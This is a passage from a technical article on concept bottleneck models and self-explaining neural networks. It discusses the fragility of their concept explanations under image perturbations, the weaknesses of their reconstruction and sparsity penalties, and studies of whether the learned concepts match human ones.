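Concept bottleneck models have the same weakness, even though people choose and label their concepts. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) made small changes to images that removed concepts from the model's explanation, added false ones, or both, without changing the predicted class. In one example, the predicted arthritis grade for a knee x-ray stayed the same while the value for a bone spur rose sharply. A doctor who trusted that value might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem the patient did not have.

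More recent studies show that concept values can also change a great deal without an attacker. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied 15 common kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and bad weather, to small photographs. They measured overlap as the number of concepts active in both the original and damaged versions divided by the number active in either, so 1 means the same concepts were active in both. For a standard concept bottleneck model, the overlap fell as low as 0.3 with noise.

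Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) found even larger changes in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*. They tested three concept bottleneck models that compute their concepts from the output of CLIP, a large pre-trained network that turns an image into a list of 512 numbers. Under the most severe damage, the most active concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model, and in 89% to 100% of bird photographs. CLIP's output changed much less. On ImageNet, the outputs for the damaged and undamaged versions of a photograph had an average similarity of 0.72, where 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

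A faithful explanation should show some of this change in the concepts, because the predictions changed too. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from between 70% and 75% to between 27% and 35%, and the explanation should change when a model mistakes a cockatoo for an egret. But wrong predictions can't account for all of the change. One model still classified 35% of the damaged photographs correctly, while only 17% of the photographs kept their most active concept. So for at least 18% of the photographs, the model's prediction was correct even though the most active concept had changed. The same calculation gives at least 14% for each of the other two models.

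Much of the instability in one of the three models came from how it scaled its concepts. Its raw concept values are tiny and nearly equal, so the model divides each one by its typical spread. Removing some random pixels from the cockatoo photograph lowered the top concept's raw value only from 0.00066 to 0.00058, but the scaled value fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the prediction changed to an egret. Checking the overall size of the raw values would have missed the problem, because that size hardly changed.

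A concept layer can make a model more robust to some kinds of change and less robust to others. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared concept bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on generated images, where they could alter either the whole image or single concepts, such as a bird's wing colour. When they searched for the most harmful changes on the bird data, the concept model's predictions held up better than the ordinary classifier's against changes to the whole image, but worse against changes to the concepts. They conclude that a concept layer shifts a model's sensitivity from one kind of change to another. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), which reviews earlier work, also describes concept values as especially easy to attack.

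The SENN's predictions are also vulnerable to attack. Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025) found in *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness* that minor unstructured noise barely reduced its accuracy, but targeted changes to the input reduced it severely.

### How to make the concepts more stable

Zheng and colleagues suggested two remedies. One is adversarial training, in which the concept encoder trains on images altered to mislead it. The other is to add a condition to the definition of a self-explaining model, to limit how fast the concepts can change with the input.

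Sinha and colleagues report that adversarial training made the concepts in concept bottleneck models harder to manipulate. Concepts that a model learned together with the final prediction were easier to attack than concepts that it learned first, perhaps because joint training ties them to the classes through spurious correlations. But learning the concepts first made the predictions less accurate, so they trained the concepts alone for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half.

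Limiting how fast the concepts change would fill the gap that the stability penalty leaves. If the concepts change at most M times as much as the input, and the scores at most L times as much as the concepts, then the scores change at most L × M times as much as the input, and both parts of the explanation are stable. *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a student project, sought to keep the SENN's concepts steady for close inputs of the same class, so that a slight change to a 4 could not produce the concepts of a 5.

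Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tested a penalty of this kind on other image classifiers, which first convert each image into a short list of numbers, much as a concept encoder does. During training, the program makes one noisy copy of each image and adds a penalty if the copy's list differs from the original's by more than a chosen multiple of the difference in pixels. This takes far less computation than adversarial training, which searches for a harmful alteration of every image.

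On handwritten digits, the best model trained with this penalty kept about 52.9% accuracy under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models trained without it failed almost completely. But accuracy only measures predictions, and a SENN's concepts can change even when its prediction stays the same. The penalty also doesn't guarantee any particular level of stability, because training checks only the noisy copies it draws.

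Some evidence suggests that limiting how sharply a network's output can change also makes its explanations more stable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports much more stable explanations for networks whose output can never change by more than their input. But its measure builds on algorithmic stability, which concerns how results vary with the training data, so it doesn't directly test whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

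Other remedies change the set of concepts or the way the model computes them. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured how much each concept changed when they damaged the training images, removed the least stable concepts, and retrained the final layer on the remaining concepts. Accuracy on moderately damaged images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the bird photographs. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped. In the model that learned its concepts from pieces of photographs, the stable concepts came from large, sharp pieces showing whole objects, and the unstable ones came from small, blurry slivers.

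Uyterlinde and colleagues instead arranged the concepts in a hierarchy, with "dog" inside "animal", and treated a concept as active only if the image fell inside its region. This raised the overlap between the concepts active before and after damage by about 0.3 on average.

Stability is easy to achieve in useless ways. Khan and colleagues note that the most stable function is a constant one. A concept encoder that gave every image the same values would satisfy any limit on its rate of change. An encoder could also meet a stricter limit by dividing all its values by 10 while the relevance network multiplied its scores by 10, but every contribution would be as unstable as before.

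## Why are the concepts trained to reconstruct the input?

The stability penalty can't prevent a self-explaining neural network (SENN) from using an opaque classifier's class scores as its concepts and keeping the relevance scores constant. Such a SENN is as accurate as the opaque classifier and perfectly stable, but its only explanation for classifying an image as a 7 is that the concept for 7 is active. This shortcut works for any task if there are at least as many concepts as classes.

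The reconstruction penalty favours concepts that describe the particular image, not just its class. The decoder has to redraw each image from the concept values alone, so if those values show only that the image is a 7, it must draw the same picture for every 7. The picture with the lowest squared error is the average of all the 7s, which is blurry. Suppose 30% of the 7s have a crossbar, and one pixel is white (1) in those images and black (0) in the rest. The decoder's best value for that pixel is 0.3, which gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A concept that recorded the crossbar would reduce this error to zero. Concepts that recorded slant, thickness and size would reduce the errors at many other pixels.

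### Fidelity, diversity and grounding

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned concepts to meet three requirements, and they rely on a different technique for each:

- Fidelity: the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. For this they train the concept encoder as half of an autoencoder.
- Diversity: a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent any input. For this they use a sparsity penalty, which keeps most concepts inactive for any one input.
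- Grounding: a person can immediately understand each concept. For this they show the grid of images with the highest values.

Only the autoencoder and the sparsity penalty affect training. The grids come afterwards, so they can reveal a meaningless concept but can't prevent one.

The class-score shortcut meets the other two requirements very well. Suppose the encoder gives the concept for the predicted digit a value of 10 and every other concept a value of 0. The predicted digit then gets a probability of 99.96%, only one concept is active for each image, and no two concepts overlap. The grids are also easy to understand because each shows examples of a single digit. The shortcut even meets the fidelity requirement if "relevant" means relevant to the class. The autoencoder counts against the shortcut because the decoder has to reconstruct the whole image, which is more than the definition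 of fidelity requires.

The sparsity penalty doesn't fully ensure diversity either. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Hussain and colleagues point out that the penalty limits how many concepts are active at once but doesn't stop them from overlapping. A single concept could also mix two properties, such as the thickness and the roundness of a digit. A blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, argues that an autoencoder alone doesn't ensure any of the three requirements.

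### The prototype network

Before the SENN, Li, Liu and colleagues had built a self-explaining classifier with a decoder, described in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017). Their network compares each input with prototypes, which are typical cases that it learns in training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola present the SENN as a generalisation of this approach.

For handwritten digits, the encoder compresses the 784 pixels into 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance between the image's list and each prototype. For each digit, it multiplies the 15 distances by learned weights and adds the results. A prototype that looks like a 6 typically has a large negative weight for "6", so being far from it lowers the total for "6". For one image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes were all 6s, with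 differently shaped loops, and the network gave "6" a probability of 99.99%.

In the SENN's terms, the distances are the concepts and the weights are relevance scores that stay the same for every input. This is the prototype network that Zheng and colleagues attacked. The class-score shortcut also has constant scores, so the quality of an explanation depends on how much the user learns from the concepts, not on whether the scores are constant. A user of the prototype network at least learns which kind of 6 the image resembles.

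Li and colleagues trained the network on a loss with four terms:

E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the classification loss and R is the squared reconstruction error. R₁ is the average squared distance between each prototype's list of numbers and that of the nearest training image, which keeps the prototypes close to real examples. R₂ is the average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data. For the digits, the weights on R, R₁ and R₂ were all 0.05.

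To find out whether the prototype layer and decoder reduced accuracy, Li and colleagues trained two other networks. One had an ordinary layer in place of the prototype layer, and the other also lacked the decoder. The full network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.24% and 99.23% for the other two. The differences are one or two images out of 10,000. On a second task, judging the angle of computer-generated cars, the full network scored 93.5% and a network with neither prototypes nor decoder scored 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154.

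These tests show that a decoder doesn't have to make predictions less accurate, at least on easy tasks. We can't conclude from them that it improves the concepts, because Li and colleagues compared only accuracy and never tested a model with only the decoder removed.

The decoder slows training. Sarkar and colleagues trained a model that also has a decoder, and each pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 6.9 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for a concept bottleneck model. They attribute the difference to the decoder.

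### How much reconstruction counts in the SENN

The reconstruction penalty can only prevent the class-score shortcut if it has enough weight in the training loss, and the SENN paper is ambiguous about what that weight is. In the loss formula, ξ is the weight of the reconstruction penalty, but in the appendix Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call ξ the strength of the sparsity penalty and set it to 0.00002.

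If that number applied to reconstruction, the penalty would do very little to prevent the shortcut. The prototype network's average reconstruction error was 4.22, summed over all the pixels of a digit. With Li and colleagues' weight of 0.05, this adds about 0.21 to the loss, similar to the classification loss of 0.31 in the worked example. With a weight of 0.00002, it adds less than 0.0001, and even an error ten times as large would add less than 0.001.

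The students who rebuilt the SENN treated the two weights as separate. The settings template published with their code for *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* gives the concept loss a weight of 1 and the sparsity penalty within it a weight of 0.00002. This reading is more sensible, but it leaves the sparsity penalty very weak. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute concept values, it adds only 0.000024 to the loss for an image with concept values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1.

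### Using the decoder to draw a concept

A decoder can also make a learned concept visible. When Li and colleagues fed each prototype's 40 numbers into their decoder, it produced mostly sharp, realistic digits. In a SENN, a user could raise one concept's value in steps, keep the others fixed, and see how the decoded image changes. Hussain and colleagues did this with a modified SENN, in which one concept seemed to control a digit's width and another its angle. These images can be more informative than a grid of examples. If a grid contains only slanted 7s, a user can't tell whether the concept measures slant or responds to 7s in general, but the decoded images show what changes with the concept's value.

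However, a decoder can draw an image from any list of numbers, including lists that correspond to no real image. When Li and colleagues removed R₁ from the loss for the car images, the drawn prototypes no longer looked like cars in the data. When they removed only R₂, some prototypes looked much alike and did not represent the full range of images. The SENN's loss has no counterpart to either term. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* tested the SENN's decoder by adding random noise to the concept values of ten images and decoding the results. The drawings were visibly worse than those of a modified model whose encoder is trained to leave fewer gaps between the values of different images.

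Even a realistic drawing of a concept doesn't show how the model uses it. One of the digit prototypes looked like a 2, but its weights were −2.69 for "2", −4.14 for "8" and −4.82 for "7", so an input's distance from it counted more against "7" than against "2". Li and colleagues suggest that the three digits share the prototype because it looks like a 7 with its tail covered and like an 8 with two of its ends joined.

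The drawn car prototypes all had the same average colour. Li and colleagues conclude from this that the network had learned not to use colour when predicting a car's angle. But a prototype in the middle of a group of differently coloured cars might have an average colour even if the encoder recorded each car's colour.

### Different concepts can fit equally well

The penalties leave the choice of concepts wide open. Let A be any invertible matrix, which means a way of mixing the concepts that can be undone. Replace the concepts h with Ah and the scores θ with A⁻ᵀθ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Every class total stays the same:

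(A⁻ᵀθ)ᵀ(Ah) = θᵀA⁻¹Ah = θᵀh

The stability penalty, ‖∇f − θᵀJ_h‖, doesn't change either. The function f is the same, so its gradient is too. The Jacobian of the new concepts is AJ_h, and A cancels out again in (A⁻ᵀθ)ᵀAJ_h = θᵀJ_h. A new decoder can produce the same reconstruction as the old one by first undoing the mixing with A⁻¹.

For example, if A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the values for the diagonal stroke and the closed loop in the worked example are replaced by their sum and their difference. A⁻ᵀ has the rows (½, ½) and (½, −½), so the new scores for "7" are half the sum of the old scores and half their difference.

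| Concept | Value | Score for "7" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original model* | | | |
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Closed loop | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| *Mixed model* | | | |
| Stroke plus loop | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Stroke minus loop | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |

Both pairs of contributions add up to 1.60, but only the original model has a contribution that counts against "7", which comes from the loop.

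The stability penalty is the same for both models. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the stroke's value at a rate of 0.1 and the loop's at a rate of 0.3. If the scores stay fixed, the original total changes at a rate of 2.0 × 0.1 − 1.0 × 0.3 = −0.1. The mixed concepts change at rates of 0.4 and −0.2, so their total also changes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. The decoder can still recover the original values from the mixed concepts, because half the sum of 1.1 and 0.7 is the stroke's 0.9 and half their difference is the loop's 0.2.

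A SENN could learn either version. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's image models, the concept encoder and the relevance network both end in a fully connected layer, which computes weighted sums. Mixing weighted sums gives more weighted sums, so these layers can apply the matrix by using different weights.

The sparsity penalty distinguishes between some of the versions. In the example, the absolute concept values add up to 1.1 in the original model and 1.8 in the mixed one, so the penalty is lower for the original. But in practice, sparsity does not guarantee a unique set of concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can learn very different concepts.

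Similar problems affect networks in which the designers fix the rules that turn concepts into answers. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and learns only from whether their sum is odd or even. It could label every 3 as a 1 and still answer every question correctly. A reconstruction penalty discourages this, because the decoder would receive the same label for both digits and couldn't reconstruct both accurately. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that minimising the penalty stops a network from merging different true concepts into one. But the network could also swap the labels for 1 and 3. Its answers would still be correct, and the decoder could still draw every digit. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) finds that reconstruction isn't always enough to rule out wrong concepts.

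A SENN has even more freedom, because it learns both the concepts and how to combine them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a model that learns both must learn them correctly. In the paper's experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

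### Smaller values can evade the sparsity penalty

The L1 penalty, a common sparsity penalty, is the sum of the absolute concept values. A model can reduce it without making any concept less active. If the encoder divides all its values by 100, the relevance network can multiply its scores by 100, and the decoder can multiply the values by 100 before reconstructing the input. In the worked example, the three values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.009, 0.002 and 0.001, and the penalty falls from 1.2 to 0.012. All three concepts are still active in the same proportions, and the predictions, stability penalty and reconstructions don't change.

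Shrinking every concept equally with A is a special case of the mixing argument. Training may not make the concept values very small, because that requires very large constants elsewhere in the network, which gradual training may not reach. A designer can also prevent the shrinking by fixing the scale of the concept values, or by limiting the size of the decoder's constants so that the decoder can't enlarge the values again.

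### Some concepts can classify while others draw

The reconstruction penalty applies to the concepts as a group, so it can't ensure that the ones behind the prediction are informative. Suppose a SENN has 20 concepts for classifying ten digits. Ten can be the class totals of an opaque classifier, with constant relevance scores, and the other ten can record slant, thickness and any other details the decoder uses to reconstruct the image. If the relevance network gives those other ten a score of zero for every class, the SENN makes the same predictions as the opaque classifier. Its explanation for a 7 is again that the concept for 7 is on, yet the stability penalty is zero and the decoder can still reconstruct the image well.

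Using fewer concepts than classes does not prevent the concepts from simply encoding the predicted class. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave their digit model only a handful of concepts, to force it to group the digits into broader types, but two are enough to encode all ten digits. If the digits are evenly spaced around a clock face, the two concepts can be the horizontal and vertical position of the tip of a hand that points to the predicted digit. Each digit's relevance scores are the constant coordinates of its place on the face, one unit from the centre. Multiplying the concepts by these scores and adding the results gives the highest total to the digit that the hand points to. With a hand 50 units long, that digit gets a total of 50 and its two neighbours get about 40.5 each, so its probability is over 99.9%. In a model with five concepts, the other three are free to encode what is needed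 to reconstruct the image.

Even the class concepts can encode how a digit was drawn. For example, the concept for 7 could have a value of 10.00 for an upright 7 and 10.05 for a slanted one. The difference would hardly affect the prediction and would be invisible in a bar chart, but the decoder could learn to magnify it.

The training loss permits these constructions, but training may not produce them. The SENN that Zheng and colleagues attacked seemed to have the opposite problem, since its relevance network appeared to recognise the digits largely by itself. Still, the constructions show that a good reconstruction is not evidence that the explanation is informative.

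The same caution applies to some newer models. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a model that predicts a single value for each concept and also learns a list of numbers for it. The model multiplies each list by its concept's value and reconstructs the image from the results. This improves the reconstruction, but the lists can hold details that are missing from the values.

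### Reconstruction rewards irrelevant detail

Squared error is summed over pixels, but the number of pixels a feature covers has little to do with its importance. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels. Suppose that in a photograph of a deer, the background covers 700 of them and the antlers cover 10, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If a concept for the background's brightness corrects an error of 0.2 at each background pixel, it reduces the squared error by 700 × 0.04 = 28. If a concept for antlers corrects an error of 0.5 at each antler pixel, it reduces the squared error by only 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The background concept therefore lowers the reconstruction penalty about 11 times as much, although the antlers are better evidence of a deer.

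This may be one reason the SENN's concepts for CIFAR-10 were mainly colours and simple patterns. Another possible reason is that its concept encoder had only two convolutional layers, which may be too few to detect complex shapes. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* notes that the penalty is also harder to apply to complex images, because they are difficult to reconstruct well.

An irrelevant concept need not harm the prediction, since the relevance network can give it a score near zero. But it takes up one of the few places in the explanation, and the user has to work out that it doesn't matter. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* argues against leaving this task to the user. Its model has a separate encoder for style, such as the rotation of a digit, and passes the style to the decoder along with the concepts, so the concepts no longer have to record irrelevant details.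 But this also makes the class-score shortcut easier, because the decoder can get the class from the concepts and everything else from the style.

Sarkar and colleagues kept the reconstruction penalty and also trained the concept branch to agree with the main classifier, which made the concepts relevant to the classification. Training a SENN already encourages relevant concepts in a similar way, because its prediction depends on them, but the relevance network can weaken this effect by doing the classification itself.

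Reconstruction is still a standard way to find concepts without labels. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes many methods that minimise a reconstruction error together with other penalties or constraints. Some of them explain an already trained classifier and reconstruct its internal numbers instead of the pixels. In one such method, ICE, the quality of the reconstruction determines how closely the concepts' contributions add up to the classifier's original output. The internal numbers may contain less irrelevant detail than the image, because the classifier has already discarded some of it. If the classifier relies on blue backgrounds to recognise ships, its internal numbers will still contain the background, and the explanation should include it.

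## Do people recognise the concepts that such networks learn?

The SENN's training loss does not require its concepts to mean anything to people. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published a few explanations that looked reasonable. The four students who rebuilt the SENN tried to find out how typical these were. They report in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that explanations that "make sense" were hard to find, and that the few they found were not representative. They matched the original accuracy on two datasets but concluded that they could not reproduce the good explanations.

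This was the impression of four people, who used no rating scale, kept no count, and call such judgements inherently subjective. But they were looking for good examples, which should have favoured the SENN.

### A test against strokes and loops

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) used a calculation instead of relying on the reader's impression. They trained a SENN with five concepts on the MNIST digits and compared its concepts with four properties that people might use to describe a digit: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. For each property, they collected example images with and without it. They then scored every test image by its average closeness to the examples with the property minus its average closeness to those without, basing closeness on a network's internal numbers rather than on pixels. They correlated these scores with the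 SENN's relevance scores.

| SENN concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that Concept 2 corresponds well to vertical lines, Concept 3 to horizontal lines and Concept 5 to loops, and that their four properties do not cover Concepts 1 and 4. This is the most encouraging result for the original SENN, but the matches are weaker than that conclusion suggests. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for only half of the variation (0.71² ≈ 0.50), and one of 0.57 for a third. Concept 5 is also more strongly correlated with the absence of horizontal lines than with the presence of loops.

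The labels are a bigger problem, because they depend only on the digit. Every 1, 4 and 7 counts as having a vertical line, however the writer drew it, and every other digit counts as having none. The curvature labels are exactly the opposite, so Concept 2's correlations of 0.71 and −0.69 are one finding. A score could do well on this test without responding to lines. For example, if all ten digits were equally common, a score that was 1 for every 1 and 7 and 0 for every other digit would have a correlation of 0.76 with the vertical-line label.

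The test also used relevance scores instead of concept values, so it shows which images Concept 2 would count heavily for, and these may differ from the images that activate it. Zheng and colleagues found signs that a SENN's relevance network recognises digits largely by itself. If so, its scores will correlate with any property that depends on the digit, whatever the concepts mean.

### Encoders that separate the concepts

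The students blamed the unreadable explanations partly on concepts that mix several properties. Their modified model, DiSENN, replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder.

The encoder of a variational autoencoder gives each concept a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single value. During training, the program draws a random value from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the values drawn. An extra penalty pulls every bell curve towards a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. For one concept, it is

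½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, so that the concept carries no information. For a concept with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1, it is about 3.8. Recording more detail therefore increases the penalty, and the encoder can't avoid this by shrinking all its values, because the random noise would then obscure them. A β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually above 1. Since the standard bell curves are independent of each other, the hope is that each concept will represent one property that varies independently in the data, such as a digit's width.

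The students judged the result by changing one concept at a time and looking at the decoded images. In their example, a 7, raising one concept turned a round blob into a 7 and then into a diagonal stroke. This concept counted towards "7" and against "5", as it should. But two of the concepts in this example still overlapped, and the students concluded that they had reduced the problem but not solved it. One reason may be that the penalty still allows some mixing. If two concepts have the same spread, rotating them into two blends leaves the penalty unchanged. The students suggested a test on dSprites, a set of artificial images whose true properties are known, but did not run it.

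VaeSENN, the model with a separate style encoder in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, uses one β-VAE for the style and another for the concepts. The style decoder also receives the correct class, so the style encoding does not have to include it. VaeSENN's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was comparable to the SENN's for stability penalties from λ = 0.0001 to λ = 1.

To assess the concepts, the blog plots the concept values of 4,000 test digits on a plane. The points for VaeSENN formed a smoother shape than those for the SENN, and they separated by digit. The blog reports no clear improvement in how distinct the concepts were from one another. Smoothness helps with drawing concepts, because a small change in a concept's value then makes only a small change in the picture, but a smooth concept can still be meaningless to a person.

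The properties in VaeSENN that would be easiest for a person to name were in the style encoder. One style number seemed to rotate a digit, and another moved the horizontal bar of a 4 up and down. But these properties do not appear in the explanation, because the model separates style from the concepts on the grounds that style should not matter to the prediction. That leaves mainly the digit itself for the concepts to represent.

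### Labelled concepts beside unlabelled ones

If learned concepts are hard to read, a designer can label some of them and let the network learn only the rest. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) combines a concept bottleneck model with a SENN in this way. Its loss contains the classification loss, a stability penalty, and a penalty for mispredicting the labelled concepts. The model weights each concept, labelled or not, by a relevance score that depends on the input, then adds up the results.

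They also had to replace the decoder, because the original SENN would not run on their large images with a 32-gigabyte graphics processor. They used a discriminator instead, a small network that receives an image's concept values and a list of internal features. It learns to output 1 if both come from the same image and 0 if they come from different images. The concepts now only have to distinguish their image from others, which is easier than redrawing it. A concept that detects the background could still do this as well as one that detects an antler.

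On the bird photographs, the combined model had 112 labelled and 144 unlabelled concepts. Its error rate was 17.7%, compared with 19.9% for the concept bottleneck model and 19.1% for a SENN with 256 unlabelled concepts and the same discriminator. With the 112 labelled concepts and only 16 unlabelled ones, the combined model's error rate was 18.3%.

Sawada and Nakamura tested whether the unlabelled concepts, which had helped the predictions, corresponded to anything people had labelled. For the SENN, they trained a separate linear model to predict the human labels from all 256 learned concepts. This is a lenient test, since a label can match a combination of concepts even if it matches no single one. The error was still 0.053, compared with 0.031 for the bottleneck model, which was trained on the labels.

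A second experiment gives clearer evidence. It replaced some of the labelled bird concepts, chosen at random, with unlabelled ones, keeping the total at 112. If the network tended to find the concepts that people use, the unlabelled concepts should have recovered some of the missing ones. The error rate rose only slightly, but the match with the human concepts fell about as much as in a bottleneck model that received no replacements. The network had found other concepts that worked about as well for prediction.

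On a second dataset, the model chose driving actions such as "stop" from street scenes. Heat maps showed that one unlabelled concept responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead at once. Sawada and Nakamura describe such concepts as entangled, meaning that each combines things people would name separately, and they call separating those things an open problem.

### Contrastive learning

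In *C-SENN*, a follow-up on the driving scenes, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) replaced the discriminator with contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing inputs. The network learns to give similar outputs for inputs that belong together, such as a photograph and an altered copy of it, and different outputs for inputs that don't.

C-SENN adds two such losses. The first gives similar concept values to images with the same correct driving action and different values to the others. The second compares each photograph with a copy in which white noise covers everything except the objects found by a detector, such as cars and traffic lights. If Rⱼₖ is the correlation between concept j on the originals and concept k on the copies, the loss is

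Σ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ Σ Rⱼₖ²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different concepts. The first sum is low when every concept keeps its value after the surroundings disappear, which ties the concepts to objects. The second sum is low when no two concepts vary together. This is a direct penalty on overlap, which the SENN's sparsity penalty lacks.

C-SENN's average F1 score across the four driving actions was 0.618 (1 is perfect). The SENN with the discriminator scored 0.539, and a bottleneck model trained on 21 human concepts scored 0.610. The 21 concepts that C-SENN learned correlated little with each other, as intended. They also correlated little with the 21 human concepts, which included "green light" and "good visibility".

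Sawada and Nakamura argue that such concepts could give people new insights into driving. They judged readability from heat maps, which were more focused than before. For example, one concept responded to the right side of each object, which they consider useful for deciding whether to turn right. But a heat map shows only where a concept responds, so the viewer still has to guess what it responds to. Many concepts also responded to several kinds of object. The first contrastive loss may make the explanations less informative, because concepts that are alike for all images with the same answer can easily become another way of stating that answer.

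### Training without the decoder

The previous section gave theoretical reasons to doubt that reconstruction leads to recognisable concepts. Sarkar and colleagues tested this directly on CIFAR-10 by removing the decoder from their own model, in which a concept branch learns to agree with an ordinary classifier. The top images for each concept had something visible in common only when the model had a decoder. They found the concepts hard to understand without it, although accuracy was slightly higher.

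Sarkar and colleagues present a few example images as evidence, with no ratings by other people. The class-score shortcut could also explain the tidy grids of images, since it would produce equally tidy ones. The model had ten concepts for ten classes, and Sarkar and colleagues observe that each concept corresponded to features of a single class, so the decoder had not prevented the concepts from matching the classes. With 100 concepts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the concepts did cover several related classes, such as tigers, cheetahs and other cats.

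Sarkar and colleagues also measured the distance (lower is better) between learned concepts and human labels on two datasets. On bird photographs, it was 1.34 for the SENN, 1.29 for their model without labels and 1.17 for a concept bottleneck model, which is trained on labels. On animal photographs, the distances were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.91. Their model closed between a quarter and a third of the gap between the SENN and the concept bottleneck model. This result is uncertain because concepts learned without labels have no fixed order, and the description of the measure includes no step that pairs them with human concepts.

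*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) makes a larger comparison, which includes two versions of BotCL, a model that extends the SENN with an attention mechanism. One version learns its concepts by reconstructing the image, and the other by a contrastive loss that encourages different concepts for different classes. With only 20 concepts, the contrastive version reached 33.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, while the reconstruction version reached 7.5%. Yet the two versions matched human concepts about equally well. Reconstruction alone cannot explain the second version's poor accuracy, because the SENN also reconstructs its input and reached 43.5%.

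### Concepts with room for detail

The paper's own model, LCBM, treats each concept as either present or absent. The encoder outputs a probability that the concept is present, along with a list of 128 numbers that describes how it appears in this image. A concept for vehicles, for example, could record colour and size in its list. The loss has three terms:

- a reconstruction term, for which the decoder receives the lists of the concepts that are present;
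- a classification term, for a weighted sum of the concepts whose weights depend on the lists;
- a term that makes each concept present in roughly a chosen share of the images, such as 20%.

The program applies the third term to each concept's average probability over a batch of images. If it applied the term to each image separately, the encoder would be pushed to give every concept a probability of 20% in every image. With the average, the encoder can give a concept a probability near 100% in one image and near 0% in another.

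The researchers used an algorithm to pair the learned concepts with human ones as favourably as possible, then computed the F1 score to measure how well they matched. They also tested a label-free bottleneck model, which gets its concept labels from the pre-trained network CLIP instead of people.

| Model | Odd or even digit | Sum of two digits | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
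| SENN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| LCBM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The SENN did better here than its reputation suggests, coming second on both digit tasks and almost equalling the label-free bottleneck model on CIFAR-100. LCBM matched or beat every other model on every dataset.

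For most of these datasets, however, the "human concepts" are categories rather than properties. They are the ten digits for the digit tasks, 20 broad groups such as flowers for CIFAR-100, and 14 types of lesion for the skin images. LCBM's concepts for the odd-or-even task aligned with the ten digits, which is a good explanation for this task because a person also decides that 6 is even by recognising a 6. It is weaker evidence about whether a network can find the strokes that make up a 6. Only the bird labels describe parts and colours, and on those LCBM scored 0.55 and the SENN scored 0.41.

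Among the three models that reconstruct the image, those with lower reconstruction errors generally matched human concepts better. On the odd-or-even task, the errors were 1.40 for BotCL, 0.62 for the SENN and 0.32 for LCBM, and their F1 scores rose in the same order. This fits the idea that reconstruction helps, but the models differ in many other ways. For example, LCBM's decoder receives lists of 128 numbers.

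### What happened when people were asked

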